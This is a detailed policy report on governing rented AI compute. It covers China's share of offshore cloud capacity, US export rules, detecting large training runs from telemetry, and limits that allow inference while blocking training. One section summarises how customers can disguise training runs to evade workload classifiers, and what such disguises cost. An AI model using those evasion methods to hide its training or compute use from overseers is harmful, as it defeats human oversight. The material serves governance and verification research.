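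The difference between buying and renting chips affected a large amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that, according to a November 2026 disclosure by the House of Representatives, ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips would have provided about as much computing power as Chinese companies were already renting in total.

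### How much computing power China rents

The most widely quoted estimate of the rented share of China's computing power comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which published it in October 2026. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports the estimate as 24% by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, while a report by the investment bank Natixis, covered in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, cites the IFP for 23% and 32%.

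ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the absolute numbers as the equivalent of 1 million H100s out of 4.6 million in 2026, and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. These are 22% and 32%, and rounding may explain the differences. "A quarter now and a third next year" is a fair summary, though slightly high for both years.

The IFP added up chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, so an error in any of these changes the rented share. For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Adding the difference of 1.3 million to the IFP's 2026 total would reduce the rented share from 22% to 17%, even though Chinese companies rented as much as before.

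The amount of renting is also uncertain, and the IFP itself calls it "hard to measure". Cloud providers and data-centre developers rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses, and Chinese companies disclose very little. Natixis estimated from known owners and tenants that 32% of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had links to China. The estimate nearly doubled, to 63%, when it assumed that every unknown tenant was Chinese. Both figures cover data centres of all kinds, so they aren't an estimate of AI chips.

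Other researchers have started from the total supply of cloud computing. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argued in May that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. Rented capacity would then make up at least 37% of China's total (60 ÷ 160). But the result depends on the share assumed, since providers don't publish the actual figure.

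ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third in April 2026 and at roughly a fifth in November, after building a new model. The new estimate rises to a third if it counts only computing power that China can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, which is close to the IFP's figure of 1 million, so the two studies seem to disagree more about how much computing power China has at home than about how much it rents. However, they may share some data, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence.

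ChinaTalk cites an independent analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Chinese companies can't legally buy these chips, so they must have rented or smuggled them, but the analysis can't show which.

The forecast for 2027 deserves less confidence than the estimate for 2026. The IFP expected renting to nearly triple within a year. According to ChinaTalk, the research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted that the amount China's largest cloud companies lease abroad would only double by 2029. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because SemiAnalysis measured electrical power and newer chips do more computation per watt, but the gap is wide. Both forecasts were made before the November 2026 rule and do not account for its effects.

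### Diversion and jurisdiction

These cases are the best argument against rules based on where chips are located. The chips were in permitted countries, belonged to permitted companies and apparently never moved, yet Chinese developers trained some of their best models on them. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) concludes that a chip's location is "only part of the story" and that who receives the computing power also matters.

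A government could have responded by restricting more places. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so a strict limit on Johor alone would apparently have covered nearly all of it. But the data centres that Epoch can track are probably larger and more visible than the rest. Restricting one place would also encourage customers to move to another, and Natixis already mentions deals in Japan and ByteDance's data centres in Finland as possible targets of the new rule. A limit on Johor would also affect people there who have nothing to do with China. The headquarters test is clearly a better way to decide who may rent.

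The headquarters test does little to stop smuggling, because the paperwork for a smuggled chip names an acceptable buyer, so the location of chips still matters. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, so smuggling is probably of the same order of magnitude as renting. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could account for some of the $3.2 billion gap, but the full amount is hard to explain without smuggling.

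No provider can switch off a smuggled chip, so a government has good reason to limit how many chips go to places where they tend to be diverted, even if every declared customer there is acceptable. The November 2026 rule does this by requiring licences for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

A data centre's location also determines which government can act. American officials can't search a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's consent, and only Malaysia can make every operator there disclose its chips. The operator's home government also has some influence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that American companies operate 48%, by investment, of a sample of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. The US government can give orders to those companies wherever their buildings are. For most of the other projects,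 it has to rely on its control over the chips or on the host government.

The November 2026 rule considers where a customer is headquartered only if the data centre is outside the United States, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia is not covered, as ChinaTalk and The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* point out. The gap exists because the rule relies on export law, which applies to chips that leave the country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. Congress could also legislate on remote access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that a revised Remote Access Security Act had passed the House with bipartisan support, but that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of such broad power over a cross-border service.

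## Telling large training runs from inference

A provider can know where a customer has its headquarters and how many chips it rents without knowing what the chips are computing. To enforce a workload-scale limit, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider must identify training jobs without reading the customer's code or data. The usual approach is workload classification, which infers a job's type from technical records.

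### What a provider can see

In addition to its billing records and its logs of power draw and network traffic, a provider may record how busy each chip is. The differences in this table come mostly from Heim and colleagues, and they describe typical jobs only:

| Signal | Large training run | Large inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Thousands or tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network | Many small groups, possibly in different data centres |
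| Duration | Days to months | As long as the service has users |
| Chip load | High and fairly constant | Varies with demand |
| Power draw | Near the maximum, with regular short dips | Irregular rises and falls |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in repeating patterns | Mostly within each small group |
| Traffic with the internet | Little | A continuous flow of requests and answers |
| Storage writes | Very large files at intervals, when the developer saves the partly trained model | Mostly small records |

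Most of these differences come from the way training works. In each step, every chip processes its share of the training examples and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange their results, wait for the slowest one, update the parameters and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the length of this cycle at about a second in a typical large run. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they communicate, so the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls about once a second, although it looks constant when averaged over a minute.

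An inference service has no such rhythm because its workload keeps changing. Its software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, and demand also depends on the time of day.

Data-centre engineers have to plan for this difference. A data centre can safely connect more servers than it could power at full load, as long as they don't all peak at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres that found a spare margin of about 21% for inference but only about 3% for training, because chips in a training run peak together. These chips also pause together, and according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a site's power can fall from nearly full load towards 20–25% within seconds and recover just as fast.

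*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that traffic between the chips inside one server may not distinguish training from inference, because developers split large models across several chips for both. The most direct evidence of training would be a change in the parameters stored in a chip's memory, but Heim and colleagues judge that providers cannot currently observe this.

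The signals also differ in how far a provider can trust them. A customer can hardly falsify the number of machines it rents or the hours it keeps them, because the provider controls both. The customer can change its power draw and network traffic by running the job differently, though this usually slows the job. On "bare metal" machines, the provider may not get reliable readings of chip load.

### A process for classifying jobs

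Heim and colleagues suggest a process that most customers would never notice. The provider first lists which of its combinations of machines and networks could train a leading model within a reasonable time and budget. The list is probably short, because providers tend to specialise in a few types of machine. It would not include the eight chips someone rents to fine-tune a speech model.

For each combination on the list, the provider then runs or simulates jobs of known types and records their signals. It uses these records to set thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Providers with similar machines would probably have to pool their records, because few can spare tens of thousands of chips for a test and only a handful of customers run the largest training jobs.

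When a customer asks for one of the listed combinations, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what it plans to run. Suppose a customer rents 16,000 H100s for 60 days and says it will use them to serve a chatbot. While the job runs, the provider's software classifies it from the signals and compares the result with what the customer said. If the chips show constant load, a regular power cycle and almost no internet traffic, the customer's statement is probably false.

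Staff follow up when the customer's declaration doesn't match the classification, or when the classifier's confidence is low. Even if the classifier is mediocre, the declaration is useful because it lets honest customers explain unusual jobs in advance and gives the provider a false statement to act on later if a customer lies.

The provider has to repeat the preparation regularly. Heim and colleagues warn that the signals depend on the model's design, the training method and the hardware, all of which change. A classifier built on training runs from 2024 may not recognise those from 2026.

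### Measured accuracy

The 95% accuracy often quoted in discussions of AI governance is for identifying which of 26 neural-network designs a training job used, not for telling training from inference. The study behind the figure used records of 3,430 jobs, all of them training, on Nvidia V100 chips in a computing cluster at MIT. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published these records as a test for other researchers in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. The task was to classify each job from about 60 seconds of readings of chip load, memory, temperature and power.

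Tang and colleagues' best method was right 93% of the time when given a minute of data from the middle of a job, but only 82% when given the first minute, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in the same way. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, reached 95% by summarising the whole job. That figure may be too high, because they appear to have divided the records by chip and so may have tested the classifier on one chip after training it on another from the same job. The two studies show that different jobs leave recognisable traces, which is encouraging, but not how often a provider would mistake a chatbot for a training run.

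The best direct test so far is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. They read nine counters built into the chips once a second, including power, temperature, load and memory use. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings to tell training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training work.

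Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the customer's job. Detailed performance analysis software records more, but Rahman and Tajdari cite one system that increases running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, which no customer would accept. Their classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, with accuracy staying above 99% when they trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth.

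Rahman and Tajdari's largest setup was a single machine with eight chips, while the hypothetical customer has 16,000 H100s, 2,000 times as many. A larger job may well be easier to recognise because its chips have to communicate more, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test this.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of the electrical current alone, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training, because the chip then mainly moves data in and out of memory and draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp chose their settings so that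 every recording of training contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of a real training job may not contain one.

Their sensor is meant for an outside inspector who doesn't trust the data centre's own readings. For the same purpose, Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training from the power draw of an entire data centre. Their method looks for the one-second rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary electricity meter.

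But Kimpson and colleagues simulated all of their data. Their method also detects the rhythm, so other equipment with a similar cycle would trigger a detection too. The 96% is best read as a prediction until someone repeats the test at a working data centre.

### Customers who disguise their jobs

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review published in April 2026, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rated 20 technical mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. Ansari rated workload classification as deployable only where customers cooperate. Where customers disguise their jobs, he rated it one step lower, as still needing engineering work, because no one had systematically tested how accurate classification remains under deliberate evasion.

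Ansari based the top rating partly on the 95% figure, which the review describes as accuracy in identifying AI training. Since every job in that dataset was training, the figure doesn't support the rating. Rahman and Tajdari's results, published two months later, support it much better.

They also began the testing that Ansari found missing. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and retrained their classifier after each round. The retrained classifier recognised every disguise it had examples of. Without examples of the hardest disguises, it detected only 43% to 87% of the training that used them. A provider that relies on classification therefore has to keep looking for new disguises.

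Disguising a training run makes it slower and more expensive, which helps the provider. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. Kimpson and colleagues estimate from small experiments that a customer using the most effective disguise against their method would need 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model. If that held for a large run, the rental bill of nearly $350 million in Heim and Egan's 10²⁶ FLOP example would rise to between about $675 million and $1.3 billion. A company might decide that the penalty for breaking the rule is cheaper than the disguise, but a government that wants the model badly enough might pay the higher bill.

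The tests are all limited because the researchers who built each classifier also designed the disguises. A determined customer would have more time, more money and a stronger reason to succeed. Ansari's judgement is no longer literally true, but no one has published a test against an independent opponent on thousands of connected chips.

### Jobs that combine training and inference

An honest customer can also be hard to classify. Developers now routinely improve language models by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. The model generates answers to a large set of problems, such as mathematical exercises, and a program or a second model scores them. The chips then update the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats.

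When a training run has a model generate answers and then updates its parameters, the generation step is the same computation as inference. Suppose the chips spend 80% of their time generating. A classifier that examined 30 seconds at a time could label 80% of the job as inference. Each of those labels would correctly describe what the chips were doing at the time, even though the job as a whole was a training run.

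A developer may also put the two activities on separate groups of chips because they suit different machines. The group that generates answers would then look much like a chatbot service, except that nearly all its answers go to other machines in the data centre instead of the internet. A provider would have to look at both groups together to see the training run.

The accuracy figures provide little evidence about such jobs. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the kinds of training they recorded, and Kimpson and colleagues' method relies on a steady rhythm that long phases of generation would interrupt. Heim and colleagues place reinforcement learning in a separate stage after the main training, which they call enhancement. They are confident only about classifying the main training and large-scale inference.

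The law has to specify whether the computation used to generate answers counts towards the size of the training run, because no classifier can determine this. In the invented example, including that computation means the whole job counts, while excluding it means only a fifth of the chips' time does, so a developer could use roughly five times as much computing power before reaching the limit.

A single cluster can also alternate between serving users and training a model. Suppose a company uses 10,000 H100s for a chatbot during the day and trains a model on them for eight hours every night. At 40% utilisation, 90 nights of training amount to about 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The cluster spends two thirds of its time on inference, so the provider could accurately label it "mostly inference" and still miss the training run. To catch it, the provider has to classify the cluster's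 workload continuously and add up the hours of training.

### Measuring size when the type is unclear

Heim and colleagues offer a partial answer to these difficulties. Even if a provider can't tell what a job is, it can measure the customer's total computation, which is an upper bound on the size of any single run. They call this measurement compute accounting.

The customer's 16,000 H100s would perform about 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days at 100% utilisation. If the limit is 10²⁶, the customer can't have broken it with these chips, whether it ran a chatbot, a training run or reinforcement learning. The provider therefore doesn't have to classify the workload, and the customer would gain nothing by disguising it.

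If the limit is 10²⁵, the same records show little about whether the customer trained a model that large. At 40% utilisation, the customer could reach the limit in about 18 days, but it could also have spent all 60 days answering users' questions. Measuring size can rule out a large training run, but it can't confirm that one took place.

Network records can sometimes narrow the range. If the 16,000 chips form 16 separate groups of 1,000, and traffic records show that the groups didn't work together, the largest possible run falls to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the customer below the lower limit as well. This works best for inference services, which often run on separate groups of chips.

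Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the speed of computation as well as the total. A customer who splits a training run between two providers may stay under the limit at each, but each provider can still see that the customer is computing fast enough to reach it.

The reply is therefore strong where the limit is high and few customers come near it, but weak for the largest inference services, whose total use can exceed the limit without any training. Unless the government is willing to cap these services too, someone still has to decide whether a job is training or inference.

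### False alarms

When a rule covers very few jobs, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly the wrong ones. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs in a year, of which 50 are training runs that the rule covers. Its classifier detects 95% of the covered runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other jobs. It therefore flags about 48 jobs correctly (0.95 × 50) and about 100 wrongly (0.01 × 9,950). About two-thirds of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies about 99% of all jobs correctly.

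The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48 | 10 | 83% |
| 1% | 48 | 100 | 32% |
| 3% | 48 | 299 | 14% |
| 5% | 48 | 498 | 9% |

Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the consequences a customer could face if a provider wrongly reports them to a regulator.

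Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% false alarm rate applies to 30 seconds of readings, while the table's rows apply to whole jobs, so it isn't comparable to the similar rate in the third row. A day contains 2,880 such periods, so a chatbot that ran all day would set off about 88 false alarms. A provider that acted on each one would investigate almost every customer, so it should look at the pattern over many hours. If the errors are random, they average out and the rate per job falls well below 3%, but more readings won't help if the classifier keeps misreading one unusual kind of job.

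Longer observation improved detection in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations. With a full day of observation and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, their method caught at least 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. For the invented provider, that would mean about 44 correct flags and 10 wrong ones.

The provider can reduce false alarms with even less effort by measuring size first. Suppose billing records show that 9,500 of the 10,000 jobs were too small to break the rule. The classifier then has to examine only the other 500, which include the 50 covered jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly flags four or five jobs, and about nine in ten of its flags are correct.

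The harm from the remaining false flags depends on how the provider responds to them. If an employee calls the customer to ask for an explanation, within the limits of privacy law, even 100 false flags a year are a modest burden for a large company. If software stops the job automatically, each false flag could shut down a service with millions of users, because the customers still wrongly flagged after the size check are those with the largest inference services.

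## Allowing inference while blocking large training runs

Because a capacity cap slows a chatbot as much as a training run, a government that is mainly worried about new models may prefer to block only large training runs and let customers keep running existing models. It can require approval before a large run starts, limit the size and length of each job, or have providers slow the links between groups of chips. Providers can also sell access to a model instead of access to machines, or state the permitted purpose in the contract.

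### What a run-size limit adds to a cap

Suppose a customer rents chips with an aggregate TPP of 12 million and wants to train a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition with which the model processes the token, and the other four go into working out how the parameter should change. The whole run takes:

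**6 × (7 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

At 40% utilisation, the customer's chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second, so the run takes about 243 days.

Running the finished model takes only 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Utilisation is usually lower for inference because the chips spend more time waiting for data from memory. At 10% utilisation, the same chips would process about 46 billion tokens a day. If an average user needs 10,000 tokens a day, that is enough for 4.6 million people.

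The cap allows the customer to do either. A run-size limit would restrict only the training:

| Limit on one run | Time to reach it under the cap | Tokens on which the customer could train the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 9 hours | 24 billion |
| 10²³ FLOP | 4 days | 240 billion |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days | 2.4 trillion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 386 days | 24 trillion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years | 240 trillion |

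If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP or higher, the customer can train its model as planned. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the customer has to stop training after 39 days, having used less than a sixth of its data, but can still serve 46 billion tokens a day with a model someone else trained. A run-size limit therefore adds little to this cap unless the limit is well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

A provider that enforced the limit using total compute alone would shut down the chatbot as well as large training runs. The chatbot performs about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, so its total passes the 10²⁴ limit after 154 days without any training. If the provider can't measure utilisation and assumes 100%, the total appears to pass the limit after only 15 days.

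### Approval before a run starts

Under a system of prior approval, the developer tells a regulator how large the model will be, how much data it will use and which chips it will run on. The regulator calculates how many FLOP the training run will require and compares the figure with a threshold. Only runs above the threshold need approval, and the cloud provider withholds the large cluster until the developer shows that it has it.

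*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) points out that FLOP suit this purpose because a developer can estimate them in advance and a regulator can check them afterwards. A limit based on a model's abilities would be closer to the actual concern, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one can confidently predict those abilities before training.

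Prior approval fails if the developer doesn't ask for it. The provider then has to detect the run on its own, by measuring the customer's total computation or by classifying the job, with the error rates described in the previous section. This is manageable if the threshold is high, because few customers rent enough chips to reach it.

The regulator also has to define a single run. Ansari lists four ways a capable model can stay below a threshold. The developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger one, enlarge a model after its first training, or have the finished model do more computation for each answer. All four are ordinary practice in AI development, so a regulator can't simply treat them as evasion.

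California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to address fine-tuning. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million. It would still have missed developers who fine-tuned a large model for less than $10 million.

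Chips could enforce the approval themselves. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working unless it holds a current licence from a regulator. It estimates that an update to built-in software could add this to existing chips within a year, if they have certain fairly common security features. Ansari describes a similar design from RAND, an American research institute, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

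A licence of this kind applies to everything the chip does, so withholding it stops inference as well as training. The regulator could instead license a fixed number of operations, which the chip would count, but the count would include the chatbot's operations too. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

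### Ceilings on a single job

A provider can also limit how many machines one job may use and how long it may run. The provider does not need to know the customer's purpose, because its scheduling software already records the number of chips and the starting time. The software rejects jobs that are too large and ends those that run too long. With a ceiling of 12 million TPP and 30 days, a single job could perform at most about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

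A cap on the number of machines per job restricts training more than inference, because a customer can split a chatbot service into many small jobs far more easily than a training run. This works only if separate jobs can't communicate quickly, so the provider also has to control the links between them.

The time limit is much weaker, because a developer can save the partly trained model and continue in the next job. The 243-day run in the example would become nine jobs of up to 30 days. As with a yearly allowance, the provider could prevent this only if it knew which jobs belonged to the same model.

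### Slow links between groups of chips

The idea of using the network to separate training from inference predates most of the evidence for it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces it to a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, which proposed a "fixed set" of chips with fast links to one another but only slow links to chips outside the set. BIS had earlier asked for comments on a similar rule, which Ansari describes as a limit of less than one gigabyte a second outside an approved group.

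The RAND version relied on restrictions built into the chips, which Ansari still considered speculative in April 2026. He thought limits in the equipment around the chips were much closer to use. A cloud provider owns that equipment, so it could impose a limit without waiting for new chips.

Copies of a model have to keep sharing updates during training, but not while they serve users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. One full set of updates is about 1.3 terabytes. If a training step takes ten seconds, each copy must send and receive more than 100 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips that serves the same model to users exchanges only text with the outside, at most about 1.4 megabytes a second. Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic between groups.

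Limiting the data rate between machines makes training runs too slow to be worthwhile, so nobody has to identify them first. To test this, Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Training produced between one and three gigabytes of traffic a second, while a chatbot averaged about ten kilobytes. They concluded that a limit of one megabyte a second would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Among the permitted uses, image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second.

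Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, though. DeepSeek-R1's parameters take up as much space as one full set of updates if both use 16-bit numbers, and loading them at one megabyte a second would take more than 15 days. The provider would have to make an exception for loading. Because each exception would be large enough for one exchange of updates between copies, the provider would need to limit how often a customer could use the exception.

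Training methods that communicate less are the main threat to this approach. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one that cut traffic between their machines about a hundredfold, and they report that the limit still worked. Such a limit could also hold for very large models, because the 15-day figure suggests that even a method that rarely exchanges updates would spend most of its time waiting. However, researchers are also finding ways to make the updates smaller. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. A test on four chips can't show how a limit would perform against the best methods on thousands, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their prototype is unrealistic in several ways.

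Link limits also burden inference. A very large model doesn't fit on one chip, so serving it may take dozens or even a few hundred chips that exchange data at high speed. The limit has to permit groups that large, and a group of that size can do a fair amount of training by itself. At 40% utilisation, 72 B200s would perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, and 200 of them about 1.4 × 10²⁴. If the run-size limit is 10²⁴, a government has to choose between allowing some forbidden runs and preventing customers from serving the largest models efficiently. If the limit is 10²⁶, the problem almost disappears, because the group of 200 would need more than 17 years to reach it.

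### Selling access to a model instead of machines

A provider can avoid most of these problems by running a model on its own chips and letting customers query it, instead of renting out machines. Customers never control a chip, so they can't run their own training software, and the provider needs no classifier or estimate of utilisation. If the provider also offers fine-tuning, it runs the job itself and knows exactly how large the job is.

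When customers use a hosted model, the provider also has some control over what they do with inference. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already monitor their services, for example for users who seek help with biological weapons, but that it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is. A company that rents out bare machines usually can't see the prompts customers send to a model.

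Hosting a model stops customers from training on the provider's chips, but they can still save the model's answers and use them to train another model elsewhere, which is called distillation. Hosting also doesn't suit customers who have their own models. A hospital that has trained a model on patient records would have to give the provider a copy of the model and patients' data, and a company that competes with the provider may be unwilling to share its model or data. So hosting is probably the most reliable way to block training for customers who only want to use a standard model, but it can't replace renting machines.

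### Contract and licence terms

The cheapest option is a contract in which the customer promises to use the chips only for inference, or not to train any model above a certain size. If the customer breaks the promise, the provider can close the account and perhaps claim damages. A government can attach similar conditions to an export licence, with legal penalties for a breach.

US licences already contain conditions on how chips are used after delivery. According to Mondaq, licences to ship advanced AI chips to the Middle East and other destinations usually prohibited companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country from using the chips, in person or over a network. These conditions restrict who uses the chips, but BIS could also set conditions on the kind of job the chips run.

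A contract term that forbids training doesn't prevent it by itself, and if the provider discovers a breach only after the run has finished, the customer already has its model. The term mainly helps by making enforcement simpler once someone has detected a forbidden run, because the provider has to show only that the customer trained the model, not that the model is dangerous. The contract therefore has to define training clearly. Otherwise, a customer that fine-tunes its chatbot every night could reasonably claim that it uses the chips for inference.

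### Is inference the safer use?

All of these approaches assume that inference is less of a concern than training. This is reasonable when the goal is to prevent new dangers, because people can test an existing model to learn what it can do, while a large training run may produce a model with abilities no one expected. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models were capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer.

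The argument for limiting only training fails if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used, or one that can do much of the work of AI research. A limit on training would then come too late, and governments would have to control inference as well, which would require more intrusive monitoring. A rule that exempts inference may therefore need revision as new models appear, even if nothing about the chips has changed.

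When the purpose is to keep a rival behind, the assumption is weaker because inference helps developers build models. At 46 billion tokens a day, the chips in the example would take 324 days to produce 15 trillion tokens, as much text as the developer used to train the model. Much of it would be repetitive or wrong, but developers can select the best answers and use them as training data, known as synthetic data. A customer allowed to run only inference on rented chips could produce the data there and train on its own chips.

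Most of a reinforcement learning job may also go unrestricted if a rule treats generating answers as inference.

Inference can also be valuable without any further training. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task, such as finding and fixing faults in software. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second continuously, the chips in the example could run more than 10,000 agents at once. What they could achieve depends on the model, but a government that fears cyberattacks may reasonably worry more about 10,000 capable agents than about one more training run. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that newer "reasoning" models perform better when they do more computation for each answer, so a limit on training restricts a smaller part of what makes a model capable.

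Permitting inference abroad can free chips at home for training. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that Chinese companies might rent computing power for smaller jobs so that they could use their domestic chips for training. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 to serve its users. If it moves the whole service to rented chips, it can train on all 10,000 instead of 4,000. So far, Chinese companies appear to have done the opposite, training abroad and running inference at home, but a ban on training abroad would give them a reason to switch.

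The switch would be incomplete. Chinese law keeps personal data in the country, which limits how much of a service can move, and Chinese-made chips tend to be in smaller clusters, which are less suited to large training runs. Still, a rule that blocks only training would deny a rival much less computing power than the size of the blocked runs suggests. Heim and Egan recommended that the US Commerce Department collect figures every six months on the computing power that providers supply to each region, including for small jobs. These figures would show such a shift but not prevent it.

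### Laws that single out training

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) separated training from other uses without setting a size limit. It named three activities that might require a licence. The first was exporting chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, the arms-embargoed group that includes China. The second was a provider starting to use chips it already has for such training. The third was an American person or company supporting the training, for example by working on it.

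In all three cases, a licence was required only if the party had "knowledge" that the resulting model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company did not require one. But companies could not avoid the requirement by deliberately failing to ask. BIS also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List, which would subject them to special export restrictions, for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule. That threat may have mattered more than the licence requirement to data-centre operators that depend on American chips.

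The policy statement defined training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while an algorithm evaluates its outputs and improves its performance. It gave no number of FLOP, chips or days, so it is unclear whether a small fine-tuning job counted. It did not mention inference, and the three activities in it all concern training, although A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* describes BIS's alert as covering both training and inference of Chinese models.

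The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold but doesn't block training runs that exceed it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The 70-billion-parameter model would fall below the threshold. Developers report their own compute figures, and Ansari notes that the EU has no independent technical means of verifying them. He also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the largest training runs keep growing.

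Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds of this kind as a way for regulators to choose which models to examine more closely, not as an end in themselves, because the amount of computation is only a rough indicator of how harmful a model may be. This imprecision matters less when a developer above the threshold only has to carry out an evaluation than when it has to abandon the project, since every harmless model abandoned is a serious loss. The EU's threshold is therefore weak support for banning training runs above the same amount of computation.

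### Treaty proposals

The most detailed proposal for an actual ban is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation. They believe that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. Their draft has separate limits for new models and for further training of existing ones:

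| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| More than 10²² FLOP, up to the limits below | The developer reports the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
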